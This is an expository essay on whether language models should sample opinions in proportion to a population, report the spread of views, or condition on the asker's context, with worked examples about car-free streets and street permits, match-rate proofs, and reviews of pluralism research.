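# When a language model should sample answers in proportion to a population and when it should condition on context

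## Five ways to answer a question on which people differ

People would give different answers to many of the questions that large language models are asked. They disagree about politics and morals, they live under different laws, and some hold false beliefs. Developers have to decide how a model should answer such questions. One proposal is to let the model vary as people do, so if 30% of some population holds a view, the model voices that view in 30% of conversations and other views in the rest. A rival proposal is to answer based on who is asking and why, which the model can ask about or infer. This choice comes up often. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer won more than 60% of respondents in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries.

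### From probabilities to a reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole reply. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines a language model in the traditional sense as this kind of distribution over strings of text. Different strings can give the same answer ("heads", "the coin landed on heads"), so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that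 convey it. For one fixed prompt, these answer probabilities make up the model's output distribution.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Two runs under identical conditions then produce the same reply, though not necessarily the most probable reply overall, because greedy decoding maximizes only the next token's probability, a point made in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Sampling picks at random, giving each token a chance equal to its probability. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1 it looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first figure to 0.869 and all but eliminates denials; raising it to 2 cuts the first figure to 0.453 and quadruples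 the chance of a denial, to 0.079. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. (Zero itself would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts "temperature 0" usually just switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.)

These settings decide whether a model that has learned a population's opinions also voices them in the right proportions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, use the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their hypothetical population 50% would expand them broadly, 30% would expand them with exemptions, and 20% would keep current access. Suppose that a model's probabilities match those shares exactly and that a single token carries the answer. The formula then gives:

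| Setting | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Temperature 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

The last row uses top-p sampling, a common setting that keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. It is meant to stop the software from producing nonsense, but here it excludes the answers of a fifth of the city's residents.

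Developers cannot always adjust how a model samples its answers. Anthropic tells developers in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* to leave out temperature, top-p and a related setting, and warns that some values return an error. A developer who wanted exact proportions from such a model could still use a separate random number to choose a view, then instruct the model to argue for it.

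### Five policies for one question

Imagine that a resident of Wu and Bodhwani's city types the question about car-free streets into a chatbot.

The model can give everybody the same best answer. It might recommend expansion with exemptions because delivery vans and disabled drivers need access. But which answer is best depends on the standard. If the standard is agreement with the largest group, the model has to recommend broad expansion, which half the city does not favor. If the standard is the strength of the reasons, the model may well choose an answer that only a minority favors.

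Under population sampling, about 500 of 1,000 residents who ask read a case for broad expansion, 300 a case for expansion with exemptions and 200 a case for leaving things alone. These proportions exist only across conversations, because each resident sees one position. Unless the reply mentions it, a resident can't know that a neighbor with the same question got the opposite advice.

Reporting the spread means stating in the reply what share of people hold each view. The model might say that half of residents want broad expansion, three in ten want exemptions, and two in ten want no change, then give each group's reasons. Everyone who asks gets the same information. This requires figures, and where nobody has run a survey, the model can list the views but has to guess their shares or leave them out.

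The model can also ask a clarifying question before it answers, such as "Are you looking for a recommendation or for the arguments on each side?" or "Do you rely on a car to get around?" But the resident then has to write a second message before getting anything useful.

Finally, the model can condition on context it has inferred. A user who has spent half an hour drafting a briefing for councillors probably wants the case for every option. Someone who has just asked about wheelchair-accessible parking probably wants to hear about exemptions first. The user doesn't have to answer a clarifying question, but the model may guess wrong, and the user may never notice that it guessed.

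The first three policies are different tasks, as Wagner and Abend show with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates a faithful record of its tosses should produce "heads" 60% of the time. A model meant to predict the next toss as accurately as possible should say "heads" every time, since any "tails" lowers its expected score. A model that has to state the probability of heads should write "60%" every time. No single output distribution does all three, so a developer who trains for accurate prediction should expect the imitation to get worse. Wagner and Abend favor having the model write out the probabilities of events.

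### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Researchers mostly discuss these choices in terms from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for building models that serve people with different values. *Position* defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or combined in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Because either condition is enough, a popular mistake can count as reasonable unless the developer adds a further filter, which the definition allows.

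A steerably pluralistic model answers a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group of people. If it is asked about car-free streets and told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should work out what that priority implies and stick to it.

A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

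$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $g$ the people whose answers count, $P_M$ the model's probability and $P_H$ the human frequency. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, put it more simply: if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model generates that opinion 70% of the time. Population sampling is this aim carried out one conversation at a time.

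The other policies match the three pluralisms less closely. Reporting the spread is Overton pluralism with the share of people who hold each view added. Without those shares, a list gives the view held by 20% as much room as the view held by 50%. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steerable pluralism helps a model act on context it already has, at least when that context is a perspective, but doesn't specify how the model should get it. Asking a question has no counterpart among the three.

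The 2024 proposal lists mostly research uses for distributional pluralism: simulating populations, piloting surveys before giving them to real people, designing survey questions, and studying the internet as a cultural artifact. In all of these the researcher wants the range of answers a population would give, so a model that always gave the most common answer would be a poor one. It would be unfair to read the proposal as a case for chatbots that choose their answers at random.

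Sorensen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that matches a population expresses harmful views as often as people hold them. They suggest that a window of reasonableness might mitigate this, though a model that drops some answers no longer matches the full population. Randomness is also undesirable where someone needs tight control over a model's behavior, as in their example of customer support. They add that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition of pluralism, since Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. For example, few residents asked for their opinion on the car-free question would recite all three positions, so a model that always recites them does not answer as the residents do.

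Someone also has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, and they leave the question open. They also note that for many open-ended questions, nobody may have data on how often people give each answer. Even a sensible choice of population can hide differences between groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that gives each group the other's opinions still matches the combined population perfectly at 50%.

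Later critics have challenged the apparent neutrality of matching a population's answers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that a faithful copy of opinion shares can obscure the social processes that produced them, including who had the standing to shape opinion. Ziems and colleagues worry that models which follow public opinion may silence marginalized views. Both objections have some force, but they apply more strongly to a chatbot than to a pilot survey, whose purpose is to find out what the shares are. I think Wu and Bodhwani are right to distinguish between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

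### Why the answers vary

People's answers can split 50, 30 and 20% for any of three reasons, and these reasons call for different policies.

People can disagree without being misinformed. Two residents who know the same facts about traffic, shops and air quality can still disagree about car-free streets because one cares more about quiet and the other about getting across town.

Or the right answer may depend on context that the question leaves out. Suppose the city has closed its main street to all cars except those of permit holders, and a driver asks, "May I drive down Main Street on Saturday?" If 30% of drivers hold permits and everyone knows the rule, a survey asking drivers about their own case would return 30% "yes" and 70% "no", and every respondent would be right. In symbols, with $c$ for the context,

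$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

The probability of "yes" is 1 among permit holders, and the probability of "no" is 1 among everyone else. All the variation on the left-hand side comes from not knowing whether the driver asking has a permit. A model that sampled its answers in a 30 to 70 ratio would reproduce the survey exactly, but it would send some drivers without permits down a closed street.

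People may also differ because some of them are mistaken. Wagner and Abend use the example of whether the Earth is flat or round. Based on a 2022 survey of American adults, they put the shares at 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because 10% of people believe in one. They find the same confusion in research on data labeling, some of which treats the share of annotators who chose a label as the probability that the label is correct.

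A rough way to tell these cases apart is to check whether fixing the context or sharing the evidence ends the disagreement. If the question is only about permit holders, the answers about Main Street agree. If everyone sees the evidence, the answers about the Earth should agree too, at least among people who follow it. Neither step ends the disagreement over car-free streets.

On most real questions, people differ for a mixture of reasons. Of the 20% who would keep current access, some may depend on a car because of a disability, some may wrongly believe that the last closure emptied the shops, and some may just like driving. A survey counts them all as one group, so a model that samples from it reproduces answers based on the false belief as well as those based on a preference for driving, each at the rate it occurs in the survey.

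## What population sampling achieves and what it costs

Whether a model should reproduce a survey in this way, false beliefs included, depends on what its answers are for. Population sampling is the best policy for matching a population, and the usual way of training language models already pushes them toward it. A single well-chosen answer does at least as well as sampling, and usually better, when the aim is to give one person a right answer or one they agree with.

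### Why training on text favors matching

Language models first learn by predicting text, and this training reduces a quantity called cross-entropy loss. When the model gives probability $q$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss is $-\ln q$. That is zero if the model was certain of the token and very large if it had almost ruled the token out. The token losses add up to the loss for the whole passage, so the same rule covers complete answers. If a share $p_i$ of the people who wrote the text give answer $i$, and the model gives that answer probability $q_i$, the average loss is

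$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

This is smallest when the model's distribution equals the writers'. The proof needs only the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality at $t = 1$ alone. Summing over the answers that somebody gives,

$$L(q) - L(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\ge\; -\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_i q_i \;\ge\; 0$$

and the first inequality becomes an equality only if every $q_i$ equals $p_i$.

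On the car-free streets question, a model that matches the 50, 30 and 20% shares has an average loss of 1.03. Giving each answer a third raises the loss to 1.10. Putting 98% on broad expansion and 1% on each alternative raises it to 2.31, because half the residents give an answer to which the model assigned only 1%. Putting everything on broad expansion makes the loss infinite. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains more generally that several continuations of a text can be correct at once, and that a model that always picked one would be penalized whenever one of the others occurred.

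Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. The logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, has this property. So does the Brier score, which measures squared error, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Accuracy does not, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out, because it depends only on which answer is ranked first. Forecasts of 50/30/20 and 98/1/1 both predict "expand broadly", and both are right half the time. The logarithmic score also suits training text, which shows only what one person actually wrote. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a proof that it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given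 to what actually happened.

The population that a language model samples from is the people who wrote its training text, weighted by how much they wrote. Wagner and Abend note that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom say that a banana is yellow. A model can therefore match what people write without matching what they believe. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from the target population, which should help to the extent that its members write what they would tell a pollster.

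### One reply for one person

Now suppose that a resident picked at random asks about car-free streets, and that the model succeeds if its answer is the one the resident holds. The resident holds answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the model, knowing nothing about the resident, gives it with probability $q_i$. The chance of a match is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Under population sampling $q_i = p_i$, so the match rate is the sum of the squared shares:

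$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

A model that always recommends broad expansion matches 0.50 of residents. Sampling can never come out ahead in this comparison. Write $p_{\max}$ for the largest share. Then

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\, p_{\max} = p_{\max}$$

because no share exceeds the largest one and the shares add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when all the answers people give are equally common. Replacing one of the two $p_i$ by $q_i$ gives the same bound for any other way of randomizing.

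How much sampling costs depends on the split:

| Shares in the population | Match rate, most common answer every time | Match rate, population sampling | Cost of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51% | 50.0% | 1.0 points |
| 75 / 25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 90 / 10 | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 50% | 38% | 12 points |

With two answers, the loss from sampling instead of always giving the majority answer is $(2p-1)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the larger share. It peaks at a 75 to 25 split. The loss is small near an even split because neither answer is much better than the other, and near unanimity because sampling rarely picks the minority answer.

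The most common answer isn't always the one that most people find acceptable. Suppose residents who want broad expansion would also accept expansion with exemptions, but nobody else would accept a second choice. Expansion with exemptions is then acceptable to 80% of residents, broad expansion to 50% and the status quo to 20%. Always recommending exemptions satisfies 80% of askers, while population sampling satisfies 53%. More generally, if a measure scores replies one at a time, always giving the highest-scoring answer does at least as well as sampling. If answer $i$ has average value $v_i$ to the people who ask, and a policy gives it with probability $q_i$, the policy's average value is $\sum_i q_i v_i$, which can't exceed the largest $v_i$. Where a question has a correct answer, as with the shape of the Earth, that answer has the highest value however many people reject it. Justifying sampling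 therefore requires a goal that depends on many replies taken together.

### Estimating, predicting and reporting

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates Wagner and Abend's three tasks of imitation, estimation and prediction. A model that imitates the record of tosses, and so estimates their distribution, calls the next toss correctly only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A model that predicts always answers heads and is right 60% of the time, but anyone who collected its replies would think the coin never lands tails.

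The model that reports the probability avoids the conflict because "60%" is the accurate answer to the question it was asked. It needs only a correct belief about the coin. For sampled replies to show the same number, the model must also call heads exactly 60% of the time, which training for accuracy does not encourage. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that the percentages models write are often poorly calibrated, but they see this as a weakness in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which further training can improve.

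The wording of a prompt can switch a model from one task to another. Wagner and Abend compare the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet" with a question that quotes it and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model continuing the sentence should write "are" as often as people do, but a model answering the question should say "are" almost every time if that is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who expect the same probabilities in both cases mistake a change of task for a defect in the model.

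Post-training moves models toward prediction because it commonly includes a stage that rewards single replies, and a model earns the highest reward by always giving the best one. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for straying from the earlier model. In an experiment that fits this account, Gu, De and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The base version of OLMo 3, a small open model, gave every digit a probability between 6 and 14%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Wagner and Abend suggest that such narrowing may be the right behavior for a model that has to predict, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs the full spread of answers.

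### The argument from many users

The calculations so far cover one asker at a time, but a chatbot answers millions. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine that 51% of the people who rate a model's replies prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A model trained only to maximize its average reward gives the first answer every time, which they call preference collapse. Penalizing the model for straying from its earlier version doesn't necessarily prevent this. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate that with a typical penalty, an answer that 80% of raters prefer can end up with 99.9999% of the probability.

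Slocum and colleagues worry that models which have become important sources of information will reinforce dominant views at the expense of minority ones. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a loop in which models favor common patterns, people absorb them, and the patterns become more common still. As a toy example, suppose that in each round of conversations 5% of people adopt whatever view the model gives them. If the model always voices the 51% view, the minority shrinks from 49% to 29% in ten rounds. If the model samples, the people who adopt its views also split 51 to 49, so the minority stays the same size on average. At that split, sampling lowers the match rate by only one point.

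Reporting the spread also avoids the collapse, without randomness. Everyone who asks learns that opinion is almost evenly divided and reads the reasons on both sides. Under sampling, each asker reads a one-sided case, and usually only the developer can compare conversations and see the diversity. Wagner and Abend make this objection to distributional pluralism, and it holds even if every opinion in the population is legitimate. Xiao and colleagues' example of why proportions matter also favors reporting. A restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, and its decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. If the chain asks once and gets a randomly drawn "vegan", it can't tell which split it is facing, so it needs the percentages.

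Reporting the disagreement requires figures, and it could still shrink the minority, because people who like to side with the majority may drift toward whichever view they hear is more common. These weaknesses are reasons to word a report carefully or leave out doubtful numbers, but they hardly justify hiding the disagreement from each reader.

The case for sampling is stronger when a single reply can't show the full range of answers. Slocum and colleagues asked a model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it frequently gave the doctor the same name. Listing the possible names with percentages wouldn't help a reader who wants a story. Variety also helps when someone can try repeatedly and keep the best result. In another of their examples, 60% of people's preferred solutions to a hard geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only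 coordinates work. A model that always uses the more popular approach fails every time, while one that samples at the 60 to 40 rate has a 92% chance of using coordinates at least once in five attempts.

Sometimes the goal is to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues had models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers while an attacker learns its habits. Inspecting each server equally often limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. Three of Google's Gemini models were told to do this, but their choices were so uneven that an attacker who picked the least-guarded server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two. This is a good reason to randomize, but the right proportions depend on the attacker's options, not on public opinion.

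The patrol example also shows that a developer can't get population sampling just by asking for it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that models told to give answers with set probabilities consistently picked whichever option was slightly more likely. A model told to split its answers 51 to 49 would then give the first answer every time, which the instruction was meant to prevent. Models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could turn a supplied random number into a draw from simple distributions, and in *Failure to Mix* models that wrote code to make the draw got the proportions right.

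### Shared risks and fair lotteries

Biologists and economists have found one setting where matching probabilities is the best policy, even though it looks irrational for each individual. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) imagine animals that nest either in a valley, where nests succeed when it is sunny, or on a plateau, where nests succeed when it rains. It is sunny 75% of the time, so a single animal always has a better chance in the valley. But all the animals face the same weather, so the first rainy season wipes out a lineage that nests only in the valley. In their simulation, such a lineage grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations and died out in the 14th. The lineage that chose the valley 75% of the time had reached 174 million by generation 25.

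The mathematics is the same as for cross-entropy. If a fraction $f$ of a lineage nests in the valley and each successful nest yields three offspring, the lineage multiplies by $3f$ in a sunny generation and by $3(1-f)$ in a rainy one. Its average growth on a logarithmic scale is

$$\ln 3 + 0.75 \ln f + 0.25 \ln(1-f)$$

which is largest at $f = 0.75$, by the proof given above. If each animal faced its own separate weather, the logarithm would drop out and every animal should choose the valley.

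A chatbot that gives everyone the same advice creates a shared risk, and some variety is a sensible hedge where a common mistake would be ruinous. But population sampling varies answers by the popularity of opinions, while the animals do well because they split their nests according to the chance of rain. Splitting them according to a poll of the animals would work only if the poll happened to match that chance. The harms from most mistakes in conversations also add up instead of multiplying, since one person's bad answer about a recipe doesn't reduce the number of people who can benefit from a good one.

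Philosophers defend randomness on grounds of fairness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the work of John Broome. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and one has a slightly stronger claim to it. Giving that patient the kidney outright treats the other's claim as if it counted for nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives both a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the kidney. Jain and colleagues add that when many employers rely on the same hiring software, the same applicants can be rejected everywhere, and that lotteries would spread the rejections across more people. Similarly, a view held by 20% of people is excluded everywhere if one chatbot answers everybody and never gives that view.

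Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, discuss a lottery that has almost exactly the form of population sampling. Jens Timmermann proposed it for emergencies in which rescuers can't save everyone. Each person gets one lot, and the rescuers save the person whose lot they draw, along with everyone else they can save at the same time. If the groups don't overlap, each group's chance equals its share of the people. The same lottery, applied to residents grouped by their view on car-free streets, would give the groups chances of 50, 30 and 20%.

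The comparison breaks down because a kidney can't be divided, while one reply can include all three opinions. Broome recommends lotteries for cases in which an equal division isn't available. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives them an even smaller role, arguing that the fairness of having had a chance counts only after fairness in the actual outcome. On either view, the fair way to treat three opinions is to include them all. It is also unclear who would hold the claim, since the residents whose opinion wins the draw are not in the conversation, and the person who is there came for help. Lotteries look more appropriate when a model helps to allocate jobs or medical treatment, where the weights should reflect the strength of people's claims.

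### When the context could be known

Sampling is most wasteful when answers vary because askers' situations differ. The overall distribution of answers, $P(y \mid x)$, averages over the contexts $c$ that askers may be in, weighted by $P(c \mid x)$. A model that samples from this average in effect picks a random person from the population and answers for that person's situation instead of the asker's.

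If 30% of the drivers who ask whether they may use Main Street have the required permit, a model that samples "yes" and "no" in that proportion answers 58 of every 100 drivers correctly, on average. It wrongly tells 21 drivers without permits that they may use the street and 21 permit holders that they may not. A model that always says "no" is right for 70 drivers and sends nobody down a closed street. A model given each driver's permit status can be right for all 100. Legal questions often have the same structure because the correct answer depends on the asker's country.

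The ranking holds in general:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)^2 \;\le\; \max_y P(y \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_c P(c \mid x) \max_y P(y \mid x, c)$$

The left-hand inequality was proved earlier. The right-hand one holds because the most common answer within each context matches at least as many people there as any answer chosen for the whole population. The difference between the middle and right-hand terms, 30 points for the drivers, is the value of information about the context before subtracting any drawback of asking.

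Context doesn't always settle the answer. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups, 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. The match rates in the two examples are:

| Policy | Main Street | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the whole population | 58% | 50% |
| Most common answer overall | 70% | 50% |
| Sample within the asker's group | 100% | 68% |
| Most common answer in the asker's group | 100% | 80% |

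Even a developer who only wants to match human answers gets worse results if the model ignores context. If the text includes whether the driver has a permit, a model that uses this fact can reduce its average cross-entropy loss from 0.61 to zero. The target is then $P(y \mid x, c)$, and a model that still answers "yes" to 30% of drivers, whatever they say about permits, is a poor match for any actual driver.

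When people repeatedly guess which of two options will pay off, and one does so 70% of the time, many choose it about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They win 58% of their guesses when they could win 70% by always choosing the better option, the same figures as for sampling and for always saying "no" on Main Street. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) tested people and baboons on closely matched tasks. They found matching only in people, and only in the simplest, two-option tasks. With three options, where patterns are harder to look for, people moved toward always choosing the best one. The researchers think people who match are looking for context, in the form of a pattern that would tell them when the other option is due. Earlier studies they review support this explanation. People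 who match on random sequences do better than others once there is a pattern to find, and people who learn that a sequence is random are more likely to stick with the better option.

The permit determines the right answer for that driver, but membership of a demographic group in Wu and Bodhwani's example only changes how likely each answer is. In that example, a model that gives everyone their group's majority view is wrong about one person in five. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend using demographic labels to define and check a reference population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard opinion. If someone asking about car-free streets mentions being 70, the model can consider how people of that age tend to answer, but the person hasn't said what they think.

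## Opinion questions: voicing one view or reporting the spread

The case for population sampling is strongest on questions of opinion. If residents disagree about car-free streets because they want different things from their city, none of their survey answers is a mistake that the model should leave out, and knowing the asker's age or address won't settle the question. Whether the model should sample still depends on what the reply is for. A researcher may want each reply to stand for one person in a simulated survey, a program may accept only a single view, such as "yes" or "no", and a resident may want help making up their mind.

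### Simulating respondents

Sampling suits a researcher who tests a questionnaire on a model before paying for real respondents. Each reply shows only one view, but the researcher reads all the replies.

A model can match the population's shares on every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half the residents want both more car-free streets and a new tram line, and the other half wants neither. A model that draws its answers to the two questions independently gets both shares right, but half of its simulated residents want one project without the other, which no real resident does. To avoid this, the model has to draw a person first and then answer every question as that person.

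If the researcher needs only the totals, having the model write out percentages is more direct than sampling replies. With 100 draws from an evenly split population, more than a quarter of simulated surveys would miss the true figure by over 5 percentage points through chance alone. Written percentages avoid this noise, although they may be wrong for other reasons. Wagner and Abend generally prefer percentages but concede that listing the options with their scores soon becomes impractical when the outputs are long, as with stories. Interviews in which people explain themselves in their own words have the same problem, so sampling remains useful there.

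### When only one view fits

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) shows how much the format of an output can change what a model appears to think. It compares three roles that models can play on questions without a consensus answer. The models gave balanced open answers and could argue opposing sides as debaters, but they took definite stances as judges who had to pick a side. They favored watching sports on television, for convenience, and vegetarianism, for health and the environment. When scientific results were mixed, as on whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to answer "no". A developer who had read only the open answers might think such a model neutral, then use it as a judge and get a verdict for the same side every time.

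A one-word answer hides the other views whether it is the most common answer or a sampled one, so the choice between the two depends on how the answers will be used. For a single user, the most common answer is more likely to match what that user thinks. If a publisher wants a thousand short opinions for fictional characters, giving the most common answer every time makes all the characters agree, while sampling gives a realistic mix. But if the output decides something for a particular person, such as who wins a student debate, sampling means that the same speech could lose on one run and win on the next.

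The developer can often change the format so that an answer can report the spread of opinion. For example, "Expand 50%, exempt 30%, keep 20%" fits on one line. Adding "people disagree" as an option alongside "yes" and "no" makes the answer no longer, and the model doesn't have to choose a side on the developer's behalf.

### What a sampled reply hides

The resident who wants help making up their mind has no such constraint, and the objection that sampling hides disagreement from each user is strongest in this case. Wagner and Abend point out that in the flat-Earth example, a model that samples may confidently tell a user that the Earth is flat and dismiss everyone else as brainwashed. They would rather give every user the same reply, which says that most people believe the Earth is round, that scientific evidence supports them, and that a sizable minority believes it is flat. This reply tells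 each user what the population believes, while sampling conveys that only across many replies. The same would be true if every view in the population were legitimate.

A sampled recommendation also misleads readers about why it was made. A resident who reads that the city should expand car-free streets because they cut noise and bring customers to shops will assume that those benefits led to the recommendation. Under population sampling, a random draw determined the conclusion, and the model added the reasons afterward. A different draw would have produced an equally firm argument for the status quo.

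A defender of sampling could remove the deception by adding a label such as "This is one of three common views. Ask for the others." But doing so concedes most of the case for reporting the spread, because the label is itself a partial report of it.

A better defense of faithful sampling is that a model reporting the spread has to decide which positions to mention and how to word them, and it tends to decide the same way in every conversation. If it overlooks a view, no user sees that view. Under faithful sampling, a view held by 5% of people gets a full and unhedged case in one conversation out of 20. Its supporters might reasonably prefer this to half a sentence at the end of every reply, and would surely prefer it to being left out. The strength of this defense depends on how well models cover the range of opinion in a single reply.

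### From varied replies to combined ones

Post-training had already pushed chatbots toward combined replies by 2023. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined whether the loss of variety that researchers had noticed after post-training was a loss of useful content. They used 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums and other researchers, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" They put these to the base and chat versions of a small Llama 2 model, Meta's open model, and drew five replies to each question.

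GPT-4 sorted the replies to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", and its five replies to the same question often disagreed. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its replies were consistent. They were also about eleven times as long as the base model's, and two replies to the same question shared about twice as much of their vocabulary.

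Lake and colleagues then checked what information was missing from the chat model's replies. For the open-ended questions, they used GPT-4 to rate how helpful each base-model reply was and how much of its information also appeared in the chat model's reply. Base-model replies containing information that the chat model had left out were mostly unhelpful. They concluded that post-training had filtered out poor content and combined the rest into one longer reply, moving the model from distributional toward Overton pluralism. They also moved the base model in this direction without further training, by putting a few example conversations in its prompt.

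The result comes from a small model more than three years old, with another model as the judge. But the pattern seems to have lasted. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in model outputs, finds that current models still tend to combine perspectives in one reply rather than give replies that differ from one another.

However, a reply can present both sides and still favor one, and many questions have more than two sides. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on people's preferences systematically favor certain positions.

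### How much of the range one reply covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people whether they felt represented in models' replies. They recruited 1,208 US participants, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions they chose, 15 concerned political disputes such as gun control and 45 concerned subjects like work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions. For each, they wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated how fully replies from eight models represented their view, from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented").

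The researchers grouped participants whose votes followed similar patterns and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group rates the reply at least 4 on average. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 at the top. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also worked out what some hypothetical replies would score:

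| Reply | Share of viewpoints covered | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Covers exactly one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 if it is always the largest |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Everything that at least one of the eight models covers | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The figure of 0.169 implies roughly six viewpoints on a typical question. A population sampler would also score 0.169 if each reply satisfied only the people whose view it voiced. Every model in the study covered at least twice that share. So even mediocre summaries do much better than sampling on the measure that treats all viewpoints equally.

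On the weighted scores, a reply that voiced only the largest viewpoint would beat seven of the eight models. One of the study's examples shows why. Participants held six views on gun control, and about 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. A reply that covered this view and a mixed position held by 5% would score 0.33 unweighted but 0.66 weighted. Voicing the majority view alone would score 0.61 weighted. Sampling would average between 0.40 and 0.49, depending on how the remaining 34% split among the other four views.

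So models that try to be balanced can fail to satisfy even the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is partly an effect of measurement, since people in a large group may disagree about whether a given reply represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The hypothetical one-sided reply avoids this difficulty because it is assumed to satisfy its whole group, and a real one might do worse. Either way, the comparison doesn't support sampling, which can't score higher on the weighted measure than always voicing the largest group's view.

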